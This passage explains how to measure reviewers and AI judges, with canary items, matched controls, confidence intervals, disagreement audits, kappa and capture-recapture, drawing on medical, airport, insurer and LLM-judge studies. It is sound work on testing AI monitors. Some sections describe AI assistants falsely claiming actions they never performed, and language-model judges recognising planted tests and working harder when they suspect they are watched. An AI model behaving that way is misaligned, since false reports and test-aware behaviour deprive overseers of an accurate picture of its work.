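Other doctors' overrides looked worse in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, where researchers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate. The overrides came from the 62 providers who overrode most often, so they do not show how often other providers' overrides were inappropriate.

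An overall rate can also hide large differences between types of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1.0%, for a combined rate of 33%. Even the separate rates partly reflect how hard the software made it to continue past each type of alert.

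### Why a rejection target does not help

A manager worried about high approval rates might require reviewers to reject at least 5% of changes. A reviewer can meet this target by rejecting 5% of changes at random, which makes both d and f 5% and leaves J at zero. If 2% of changes are defective, even a reviewer who catches every defect must reject three sound changes for every two defective ones to meet the target.

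Targets for speed can also favour whichever verdict takes less work. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, says, "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers." Cigna's target was for speed rather than denials, but according to Day and another former director, denying was faster because nurses had already written the justification. Cigna says that approving everything would be quicker and that it does not reward denials.

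Rucker and Armstrong reconstructed the score on Cigna's dashboard from the number of cases a doctor handled, the time allotted to each type and the hours worked. An advance request for treatment counted as four minutes. Day said she had found serious errors in the nurses' files, including one that named a newborn's mother as the patient. Finding such an error took time but did not raise the score. Cigna says that the formula may be inaccurate and that the dashboard mainly helped it plan staffing.

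A rejection target also makes the log less useful for detecting vacuous approval. Suppose 10% of changes are defective and a reviewer who rejects 3% at random starts rejecting 10% at random to meet a target. The largest share of defects the reviewer could have caught rises from 30% to 100%, while the share actually caught rises only from 3% to 10%. If reviewers reject the same share of every batch to meet the target, the approval rate will not fall in a worse batch, even when they choose their rejections well.

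## Planting items with known defects

Because a log of verdicts does not show which items were defective, a team can plant canary items, which have known defects, among the real items and see whether the checker rejects them. A clean control is a sound item that matches the canary in everything but the defect. The share of canaries rejected estimates d, the share of controls rejected estimates f, and the difference estimates J.

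### Choosing defects and building controls

The team starts by choosing which defects to plant, ideally from failures that have already happened. The coding team could take bugs that reached customers and put them back into current code. If there is no record of past failures, the team can plant violations of written standards. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a trial whose organisers planted ten errors in each test paper by breaking medical reporting guidelines.

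*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a canary test that is a good model. The judges in the test decided whether an AI personal assistant had met a stated requirement of its task. The researchers planted 13 kinds of fault in records of the assistant's work, 12 of them based on a published taxonomy of agent failures. They made 49 pairs for each kind of fault, 637 in all, and each pair had a faulty version and a control from the same record.

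A control should go through the same kind of editing as its canary. For one kind of fault, the researchers added a claim to the assistant's final reply about something it had never done, and in the control they added a claim about something it had done. A judge that objects to any added claim would reject both versions and gain nothing. The researchers also screened out ambiguous cases. For example, when they deleted the record of an action, they used only runs in which the assistant had not successfully done the same thing twice, because a duplicate would have left the "faulty" version without a fault.

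All the judges ran on the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Judge | Detection | False rejection | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric, given the full log | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf, given the full log | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

The controls show that Agent-as-a-Judge is much worse than Gandalf with the full log of the assistant's actions, although it looks slightly better on detection alone. Sauron is the researchers' own system and can inspect both the log and the final data, so a test built around those two sources favours it.

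In one of the 13 kinds, an outside service fails and the requirement is only that the assistant tried, so "met" is the right answer for both versions. A judge that always answered "met" would therefore average 0.08, and neither Archipelago nor Gandalf on its default settings did appreciably better. An average can also obscure a complete failure on one kind of defect. Autorubric with the full log scored −0.94 when the assistant's report conflicted with the stored data, which Autorubric could not inspect.

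### Running the test

The checker must not be able to tell which items are canaries, so each one needs a plausible author, description and size. Whoever writes a canary should not review it. People who tune an LLM judge or a set of rules should not see the canaries either. The text-matching rules described earlier did much worse on actions their developers had not used to patch them. Sanayei and colleagues finalized their prompts before running the test.

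Canaries planted at the start of a chain help to estimate the joint miss rate of all its stages. But the LLM judge may reject most of them before the engineer sees them. To measure what the engineer adds, the team needs canaries that the judge has approved, because in practice the engineer sees only defective items that the judge has approved.

Canaries should also be a small share of the work, perhaps one canary and one control for every hundred real changes, because they take up review time that may already be scarce. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, estimate that fully reviewing what their research agents produced in a few weeks would take them months.

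An approved canary must not be able to cause harm. The coding team could keep its list of canaries hidden from the checkers and have the release system discard every item on the list after the last verdict. The team should test this safeguard before planting any canaries, because a fault in it could send a real bug to customers. Anthropic took a similar precaution in its study of 1,053 testers.

Finally, the team records every verdict and decides in advance how to count an abstention. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) gave 18 language models eight altered research packages and their eight clean controls, and told the models to abstain if they lacked evidence. The models flagged 104 of 144 altered cases and 1 of 144 clean ones. They reached no verdict on the other 40 altered cases and on 69 of the clean ones. If a pipeline lets undecided items through, d is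 72%, f is 1% and J is 0.72. If it blocks them, d is 100%, but f is 49% and J falls to 0.51.

### How much a given number of canaries can show

Suppose the team plants 50 canaries and 50 controls, and the judge rejects 40 of the canaries and 3 of the controls. Then d is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%, and f is 6%, with an interval from 1% to 17%. With n canaries and m controls, an approximate 95% interval for J is

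J ± 1.96 √[d(1 − d)/n + f(1 − f)/m]

which here runs from 0.61 to 0.87. If the judge had rejected 2 canaries and 3 controls instead, the interval would run from −0.11 to 0.07. Fifty pairs are therefore enough to show that a checker's approval of these defects carries almost no information.

The formula breaks down when a rate is 0% or 100%, but an exact limit is easy to derive. A checker with detection rate d misses all n canaries with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest detection rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

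d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the two network verifiers that accepted all 24 altered dossiers, the limit is 11.7%. (The figure of 14% given earlier comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% at each end.)

The same formula gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the miss rate of a checker that catches all n canaries. After 30 catches in a row, the true miss rate could still be 9.5%. Lijo applies this rule to drafts and calculates that showing a defect rate below 0.85% requires auditing 352 drafts and finding no defects.

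Much smaller samples can expose a very poor checker. Suppose a team wants to know whether a checker catches 10% of defects or 80%. It plants six canaries and passes the checker if it rejects at least three. A checker with 10% detection would pass 1.6% of the time, and one with 80% detection would fail 1.7% of the time. Finer distinctions need many more canaries:

| What the team wants to establish | Independent canaries needed |
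|---|---|
| Whether detection is 10% or 80% | 6 |
| Whether detection is 70% or 80%, with a 5% risk of error either way | about 200 |
| That the miss rate is below 1% | 299, with no misses |
| That the miss rate is below 1%, after one miss | 473, with no further misses |

Even a good checker will often fail the strictest test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% would catch all 299 canaries only 22% of the time.

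The Bashi AI team merged 786 changes in twelve weeks. At one canary per hundred changes, it would take about nine weeks to plant six canaries and nearly nine years to plant 299. Canaries in a live queue can therefore expose vacuous approval within weeks, but would take years to show that a human reviewer is excellent. An LLM judge can be tested on hundreds of canaries in a separate batch, provided it gets the same prompt and evidence as in the live pipeline.

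### Why variants of one item count for less

These sample sizes assume independent canaries. If a team plants four bugs in copies of the same file, a reviewer who finds that file confusing may miss all four. The 24 altered dossiers came from only six originals. If verdicts on the four variants of each original have a correlation of ρ, the formula used earlier for panels of judges gives the equivalent number of independent canaries:

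24 / (1 + 3ρ)

If results for the four variants have a correlation of 0.5, the 24 dossiers provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and the upper limit on the detection rate rises from 11.7% to about 27%. If the four variants always give the same result, the dossiers are equivalent to six independent ones and the limit is 39%.

Running more judges on the same canaries does not add independent examples. Waks and Glocker collected 288 verdicts but stress that these are repeated evaluations of eight pairs, not independent examples. Eighteen verdicts on one missing file provide good evidence of how judges handle that file, but little evidence of how they handle missing files in general.

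The best remedy is to take each canary from a different source item. If that takes too many resources, the team can still calculate a valid confidence interval by resampling whole source items instead of single verdicts. Lijo did this in the experiment with the AI reviewer, grouping all reviews based on the same set of company filings.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have long used planted threats to test X-ray screeners. Threat image projection software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's real bag, and the screener should flag it. The threat exists only on the screen, so missing it lets nothing dangerous through.

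According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), projecting threat images into X-rays of baggage makes threats less rare, which should improve detection, and gives screeners feedback that real threats are too infrequent to provide. It also measures screeners' performance. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who detects too few of these images must retrain and pass an X-ray test before returning to work.

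In the United States, airport security directors check the results every month, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Screeners who fall below a confidential target must retrain. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also ran about 6,500 covert tests a year, in which role players tried to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. Covert tests are much more expensive, but they test the whole procedure, not just how well screeners read images.

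At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged 34% unrealistic, after a correction for how the sample was drawn. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and some scenes made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

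Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would catch. The unrealistic images alone cannot have inflated it much, because even if screeners caught all of them, they must also have caught about 82% of the rest to reach 88% overall. Real threats might still be harder to spot than the realistic images, because someone has tried to hide them. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who catch more projected threats also do better in a certification test.

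The hit rate doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, f. But real threats are so rare that the share of ordinary bags a screener flags is very close to f. Similarly, if a release gate's log shows that it rejects a share r of real items, f is at most r/(1 − q), where q is the defect rate. For example, a gate that rejects 3% of changes when 2% are defective has an f of at most 3.1%. Matched controls are still useful because they can show whether the checker is reacting to the editing rather than the defect.

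GAO found that some airports in the US programme failed to send their scores to the national database because of incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads. The missing scores limited what the TSA could learn for training. GAO also reported that the TSA itself considered the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable.

### Errors planted in research papers

Medical journals have also tested their reviewers with planted errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial at the *BMJ* that randomly assigned 607 reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Training made little difference. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

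The sample was large, with between 418 and 522 reviewers for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The result also fits other studies of this kind. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that no reviewer in those studies found every error and some found none. Detection rates for individual errors varied widely around the average. More than 60% of the *BMJ* reviewers noticed biased randomisation, the error they found most often.

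Reviewers who find only a third of the errors may still reject more than a third of the bad papers. In an earlier *BMJ* test, the editor planted eight errors in a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. One reviewer later wrote to *Times Higher Education* that the paper had seemed so poor that listing three fatal flaws was enough. The reviewer had called it unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted more. This reviewer reported only three of the eight errors but correctly rejected the paper. A canary should therefore contain a single defect, and the team should record whether the checker rejected it for that defect.

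All three papers in the 2008 trial contained planted errors, so the trial, like the studies of AI peer reviewers, gives no false rejection rate.

### Are planted defects easier to find?

If planted defects are more obvious than natural ones, a checker can score well on them and still miss most real defects. Lijo raises this concern about the errors planted in the AI reviewer's drafts, citing Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. They asked five language models to review 100 code changes with planted bugs and 50 real changes, and scored each model on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bugs found with the share of comments that were correct. The best model scored 0.85 on the planted bugs and 0.07 on the real changes.

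That comparison exaggerates the difference. The typical planted change was 5 lines long and the typical real one was 117, so the real bugs were harder to find for reasons unrelated to planting. The real changes were also bug fixes, and the answer key counted as a bug every piece of code that a fix removed or altered. Some of those edits were only tidying, and a reviewer who saw nothing wrong with a correct fix could have been right. On another set of 50 real changes, where people had written the answer key, the same model scored 0.36 and found 41% of the known problems. That score is still less than half its score on planted bugs, so the concern is justified even though the gap is smaller than twelvefold.

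Planted defects can also be harder to catch than natural ones. Sanayei and colleagues tested the same judges on 2,586 requirements from real runs, which people had marked as met or unmet. Gandalf, on its default settings, caught 94% of the unmet requirements but only 52% of the planted faults. Many of the planted faults were visible only in the log, which Gandalf did not receive. Sauron caught 97% of each.

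A canary score depends on the mix of defects the team planted. In one experiment, Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures that came from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Teams should report the catch rate for each kind of defect separately and plant defects in real items of ordinary length, using past failures where they can.

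When planted defects are easier to catch than real ones, a low score is more informative than a high one. A checker that misses most of the planted defects will probably miss most of the real ones too, but a checker that catches them may still miss real defects that are harder to find.

### Canaries can change how hard people look

Planting canaries raises the defect rate, which may make a checker more careful. Adding one canary and one control per hundred changes raises a 2% defect rate to 2.9%. Suppose an engineer knows the rate has risen and takes a missed canary as seriously as a missed real defect. In Lijo's model of checking, with the costs given earlier, the engineer's detection rate would rise from 58% to 71%.

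The change is greater when defects are very rare. At a defect rate of 0.5%, the same engineer would ordinarily check nothing. Canaries would raise the rate to about 1.5%, and the engineer would then catch 42% of defects. The engineer would appear to be a moderately useful checker, but only because the canaries had made defects more common.

The extra care that canaries prompt is mostly an advantage in a permanent programme, as airports intend, because it also catches real defects. The low-prevalence effect is another reason to expect some benefit from making targets less rare. But a team that plants canaries for a month and then stops may wrongly assume that the result still holds. It can check whether canaries affect reviewers by varying the share of canaries and seeing whether detection changes. An LLM judge that reviews each item in a fresh session has no information about the canary rate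 unless its prompt states it.

### Recognising a canary

Extra care catches real defects only if the checker looks for defects in general. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that airport screeners might start looking for the marks the software leaves instead of for weapons. A language model could likewise recognise an artificial edit, or infer that someone is testing it, and then check more thoroughly than usual.

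A team can test whether its canaries are recognisable by giving a separate person or model a mixture of canaries, controls and untouched items and asking which ones were edited. If the answers are no better than guesses, the checker probably cannot tell either. The team can also compare how often the checker rejects controls and ordinary sound items. A much higher rate for controls suggests that the checker is reacting to the editing. If the pipeline logs effort, as Lijo's experiment did by counting lookups, a checker that opens more files for controls than for similar real changes may have noticed the test.

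Some signs that a threat is planted are easy to remove. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more threats onto bags, where they look more realistic, while keeping some on trays so that screeners keep checking them. Another option is to prepare complete images in advance and discard the unconvincing ones, but this works only where screeners cannot see the real bag.

Recognition usually makes a checker look better than it is, so it gives little reason to doubt a very low score.

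### Defects that nobody thought to plant

Like the hand-written program that checked the altered dossiers, a canary test covers only the kinds of defect that its designers thought of.

Waks and Glocker's results show how much can depend on which defects are planted. Six of their eight faults left a contradiction inside the package, such as a file that no longer matched its recorded fingerprint, and between 16 and 18 of the 18 models flagged each one. The other two faults were omissions. Two models noticed a missing statement of how the data had been divided, and one noticed a missing results file. A test with only the six contradictions would have suggested that the models caught nearly everything.

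The models may have missed the omissions because they did not have the full approved plan, and not because they were careless. Whether a missing file is a defect depends on what the plan required. If one plan requires the file and another does not, the two packages can look identical, even to a skilled checker. Before using a canary, the team should ask someone with the same evidence as the checker to find the defect. If that person cannot, the checker needs more evidence, and a more capable checker will not help.

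The team can widen the test by adding each new kind of defect that gets through the pipeline. It can also withhold some kinds from the people who tune the checker, to see how well the checker handles defects it wasn't tuned to catch. But the team can only plant kinds of defects it knows about, and finding the ones the pipeline misses requires someone to recheck real items that it has already approved.

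## Independent re-review and disagreement audits

In a disagreement audit, a team draws a random sample of items that a checker has already decided, gives them to an independent reviewer, and compares the two sets of verdicts. Because the items come from real work, the audit can expose kinds of defects that nobody thought to plant in a test.

### Running the audit

Suppose a checker has approved 4,850 of 5,000 changes and rejected 150. The team samples one in ten approvals (485) and one in three rejections (50) and sends them to an engineer who has not seen them before. The engineer gets them mixed together, without the checker's verdicts. If the engineer and the checker disagree on a change, a third person settles the case.

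Suppose the audit finds that 5 of the sampled approved changes and 30 of the sampled rejected changes are defective. Each audited approval stands for ten and each audited rejection for three, so about 50 defects escaped and 90 were caught. The detection rate, d, is 90/140, or 64%. The other 60 rejected changes were sound, so the false rejection rate, f, is 1.2% and J is 0.63. The estimate of d is imprecise because it relies on only five defective changes among the audited approvals. The 95% confidence interval for that count corresponds to between 16 and 116 escaped defects, or a detection rate between 44% and 85%.

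An audit of only the rejections would have shown that 60% of them were correct, whether the checker had let through 5 defects or 500. It could not have measured d, which depends on the number of defects that escaped, and those are all among the approvals.

The team can sample risky changes more heavily if it knows each change's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random samples with known probabilities for auditing LLM judges, because a judge's error rates on one agent's work may not hold for another's.

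The second reviewer also needs evidence beyond the file that the judge saw. An engineer who receives only that file will probably miss whatever it leaves out, as with the recordings that lacked their tool calls.

In Dutch breast screening, blind re-review found cancers that the first reader had missed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a first radiologist read 99,013 screens and recalled 2,928 women for further tests, which found 616 cancers. A second radiologist, working blind, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. The first radiologist therefore caught at most 88% of the cancers present, since both may have missed some.

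Those 530 false alarms show why someone has to settle disagreements. Checker A from the earlier example approves 970 changes, 4 of them defective. A second reviewer with the same error rates would flag about 17 of the 970, and only 3 of those would be defective. A team that counted every disagreement as an escaped defect would report about four times the actual number.

Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, measured how reviewers' mistakes distort estimated error rates in simulated radiology audits. The simulated radiologists were wrong in 17% of cases, and their reviewers in 13% to 22%. Treating every disagreement as the radiologist's error overestimated the radiologists' error rate by 9.4 percentage points. Majority votes among three reviewers still overestimated it by about 3 points. The researchers then used 300 cases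 with three reviews each to estimate how often a reviewer who disagrees is right, and applied that estimate to cases with a single review. This reduced the error in the estimated rate to 0.6 points. But the simulated radiologists made mistakes at preset rates, so the test seems to have left out images that are hard for everyone.

Reviewers may also be lenient with colleagues. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* notes that routine peer review in radiology finds far less disagreement than blinded studies, where it can reach 30% or more. Some people attribute this to reluctance to criticise colleagues, though the studies also include more abnormal images, which leave more room for disagreement. Removing names from the audited items takes little effort and deals with any reluctance to criticise colleagues.

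### Agreement and kappa

The simplest summary of an audit is raw agreement, the share of items on which both reviewers gave the same verdict. It can be high just because both approve almost everything. Here two checkers have each judged the same 1,000 changes:

| | Second approves | Second rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approves | 949 | 25 | 974 |
| First rejects | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| Total | 974 | 26 | 1,000 |

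They agree on 950 changes, or 95%. But two checkers who each rejected 26 changes at random would agree about as often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here Pₑ is 0.974² + 0.026², or 0.949, so kappa is 0.01. If each checker had rejected half the changes, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

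A kappa near zero doesn't prove that both checkers are vacuous. If two checkers reject the same share r of items and make their errors independently, then on average

κ = q(1 − q)J₁J₂ / [r(1 − r)]

where q is the defect rate. Kappa is then zero if either checker's J is zero. Two checkers could also have a low kappa because they look for different defects, which would make them a useful pair.

Kappa also falls when defects are rare. Two independent checkers as good as Checker A would have a kappa of 0.42 at a defect rate of 2% and 0.64 at 50%. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes values from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate agreement, so the same pair would reach moderate agreement at the 50% rate but not at 2%.

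Researchers interpret such low values differently. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), an LLM judge and human annotators looked for violations by coding agents. Kappa was 0.85 for one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare ones, and the paper attributes these low values largely to rarity. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found high agreement but low kappa among three LLM judges in a category where nearly every label was "false", and concluded that the judges did not agree on which answers to flag. Both explanations can be true at once. With only a few violations, kappa cannot distinguish a vacuous judge from one that disagreed on a few cases.

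Some researchers therefore replace kappa with other statistics. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which do not drop sharply when one label dominates. They are worse than kappa for detecting vacuous approval, because the two checkers in the table would score 0.90 on PABAK and 0.95 on AC1. Publishing the four counts and the share of rejected changes that both checkers rejected is more useful. In the table, both checkers rejected only 1 of the 51 changes that either rejected. For two independent copies of Checker A, the share would be about 28%.

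A high kappa can also be a warning. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) point out that very high agreement may mean the second reader adds little. They calculated kappa for 81 pairs of readers at a Scottish screening service. It averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96, though some pairs had read few cases together. Second readers, who could choose to see the first reader's opinion, agreed more with colleagues more experienced than themselves.

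### Comparing shown and hidden verdicts

A team can test whether a reviewer defers to the first verdict by showing it on randomly chosen items and hiding it on the rest. Because the items are chosen at random, any increase in agreement beyond chance when the verdict is shown comes from seeing it.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) is a non-randomised study of 1.12 million women at 43 English breast screening centres, some of which hid the first reader's decision from the second. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible.

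This effect almost disappears in the overall figures because first readers recalled only about 5% of women. Across all cases, disagreement was 3.57% with the decision hidden and 3.37% with it visible. The corresponding kappas are 0.62 and 0.66, respectively. A team should therefore compare agreement separately for each first verdict.

The second readers showed no sign of following the first reader's all-clears. Among women attending their first screening whom the first reader had not recalled, the second reader recalled 2.3%, whether or not the first decision was visible. One possible reason is that a reader who cannot see the first decision still knows it is probably an all-clear. An engineer who reviews only changes that the judge has approved can also infer the approval, so hiding it tests nothing. For a useful test, the team would have to mix in some changes that the judge rejected.

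The centres may also have differed in other ways. First readers recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader was blind (5.09% against 5.35%), even though first readers always decide before the second reader does. Randomly choosing which items have the first verdict hidden, within one team, avoids this problem, but a small effect takes many items to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a difference the size of the English one would require about 1,150 first-reader rejections in each group. If an engineer rejects 60% of the judge's rejected changes when the verdict is hidden and 95% when it is visible, about 25 rejected changes in each group would be enough.

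Deference does harm only when the first verdict is wrong, so the team also needs to know which verdicts were right. Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected when the first reader's decision was hidden, but a slightly higher share of recalled women had cancer, 22.1% compared with 20.6% when the decision was visible.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

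Resolving disagreements between two reviewers doesn't uncover defects that both approved. Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, estimates how many such defects there are from how much the reviewers' findings overlap. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen used the method for fish in 1896 and Lincoln used it for waterfowl in 1930.

Suppose two engineers independently review the same software module. One finds 12 real defects and the other 10, with 6 in common. The second engineer found half of the first one's defects. If those are typical, the second engineer finds half of all defects, so 10 is half of the total:

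N = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, which leaves an estimated 4 unseen. The estimate is rough because the counts are small. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives a total of 19.4 with a 95% interval that reaches 25, so there could be anywhere from zero to nine unseen defects.

The method assumes that all defects are equally easy to find and that the engineers' misses are independent. If the module also has 30 security holes that neither engineer can recognise, the engineers still find 12 and 10 defects, with 6 in common, so the estimate is still 20 but the true total is 50. Smaller differences in difficulty also make the estimate too low. In the earlier example of two checkers that struggled with the same half of the defects, about 7 of every 100 defects escaped both, but this formula would predict between 2 and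 3.

The estimate can be far off. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), AI models reviewed code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. In one pair of runs, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 102 errors, with 17 missed by both models. The actual number missed by both was 65. Some kinds of error were much harder to find than others. Across its runs, Claude caught 48% of factual errors but only 19% of missing functions. The counts are approximate because a program matched the models' comments to the planted errors and Song did not check the matches by hand. But matching mistakes would have to be very common to explain the gap of 48 between the estimated and actual number of missed errors.

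The estimate can also be too high. If one engineer looks for crashes and the other for security holes, their lists will have few defects in common even if together they find nearly all of them. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because they usually appear on only one engineer's list. The team should therefore confirm each defect before counting it.

### Error rates without an answer key

Latent-class models estimate each checker's error rates from the verdicts alone. They treat whether each item is defective as unknown and find the defect rate and error rates that best explain the pattern of approvals and rejections.

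A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a widely used version in 1979. It starts with a guess at which items are defective, such as the majority verdict, then calculates each checker's d and f. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is defective, giving more weight to checkers that seem more accurate. It repeats the two calculations until the estimates stop changing noticeably.

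Three checkers are enough in principle. Their verdicts on an item can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns (the defect rate, plus d and f for each checker). Two checkers provide only three numbers for five unknowns. In 1980, S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed that two checkers are enough if both review two batches with different defect rates. The two batches provide six numbers for six unknowns (the two defect rates, plus d and f for each checker). This resembles the two-batch comparison of approval rates described earlier, but the team does not need to know the defect rates in advance.

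All this depends on assumptions that verdicts alone may not be able to test:

- Once we know whether an item is defective, one checker's verdict tells us nothing more about another's.
- In the Hui-Walter method, each checker's error rates are the same in both batches, and the defect rates differ.
- The checkers do better than chance. Otherwise, a model that swaps "sound" and "defective" fits the data equally well.

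The first assumption is the least plausible for language models. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that because models share training data and methods, their errors can be related in many ways, so their verdicts give only a range of possible error rates. A latent-class model finds whichever hidden division best explains why the checkers agree. If three LLM judges all reject changes with short descriptions, it may sort the changes by description length and estimate that all three judges are highly accurate.

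The third assumption rules out a vacuous checker from the start. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models repeated verdicts from one language model, requires J to be above zero. Its smallest model barely met this requirement, accepting 88% of valid items and 79% of invalid ones (J = 0.09).

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A small sample with trusted labels avoids many of these assumptions. It gives direct estimates of d and f, which a team can put into the earlier formula for the defect rate, q = (1 − f − a)/J. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, it is the estimate plus or minus

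(1.96 / J) × √[a(1 − a)/n + q²d(1 − d)/m₀ + (1 − q)²f(1 − f)/m₁]

where n is the number of items that the judge has graded, m₀ is the number of labelled defective items and m₁ the number of labelled sound ones.

If a judge with a d of 70% and an f of 10% approves 84% of a very large batch, the formula gives a defect rate of 10%, so the true pass rate is 90%. With 100 labelled sound items and 100 labelled defective ones, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. Nearly all of that comes from uncertainty about f, since most of the batch is sound. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a few items of each kind first and then choosing the best split. Here, about 170 sound items and 30 defective ones would cut the margin to 7 points. That split suits a team estimating the pass rate, but a team checking whether the judge misses defects needs more defective items.

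In this example, the team would do better to ignore the judge. If people labelled 200 random items and counted the sound ones, the estimate would have a margin of about 4 points. The team also wouldn't need to find 100 defective items, which at this defect rate means labelling about 1,000 items. With a better judge (d of 95%, f of 2%), the correction would have a margin of about 3 points and would be worth using if the team already had enough labelled defects.

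An alternative that copes better with a J near zero is PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares with this correction. It starts from the pass rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it:

pass rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all items − judge's rate on the labelled items)

The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, the best λ is zero, and the estimate uses only the human labels. PPI++ needs new labels for each AI system that the judge grades. Lee and colleagues' correction can use the same labels for several systems, but only if the judge's error rates are the same across them.

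Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain errors, the estimated rates measure how often the judge agrees with the labeller rather than how often it is right.

### Appeals as an audit

When people can appeal decisions, their appeals serve as an audit that nobody had to organise. The largest public example comes from Medicare Advantage, where private insurers cover older and disabled Americans and require advance approval for some treatments. As in the Cigna case, the reviewer checks a proposed denial, which is defective if the patient was entitled to the treatment.

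Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their representatives appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

As with Cigna's appeals, people chose which denials to contest, so these figures are weak evidence about the rest. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. KFF adds that some of the overturned requests may simply have lacked a document at first.

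The same problem makes it hard to compare insurers. Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser 51.0%, but patients appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials. Either overturn rate could reflect who appeals as much as how carefully the insurer decides.

A random sample removes this selection. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's Office of Inspector General randomly sampled 250 of the denials of advance approval that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Experts checked the eligible cases against Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians read the medical records where the question was clinical. The office estimated that 13% of the denials were of requests that met the rules and would probably have been approved under traditional Medicare. An earlier report from the same office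 had found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The periods differ, and the earlier figure includes refusals to pay for care already given, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

Appeals also left many wrong denials in place. KFF's figures imply that in 2019 insurers overturned roughly 6% of all denials after an appeal, while the random sample suggests that 13% were wrong.

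The reviewers in the inspector general's audit knew that the insurer had denied each request, so the audit was not blind. A panel of three physicians discussed every case in which the first physician considered the treatment necessary, but when that physician agreed with the insurer, the panel discussed the case only if the physician asked. Some wrong denials may therefore have passed both reviews. The 13% also depends on the standard used, because some insurers had applied their own clinical criteria and the inspector general could not tell from Medicare's guidance whether that was allowed.

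Because the audit sampled only denials, it cannot show how many improper denials the insurers' own reviewers had stopped, which is needed to calculate the reviewers' detection rate. It also cannot show how often insurers approved treatment they should have refused.

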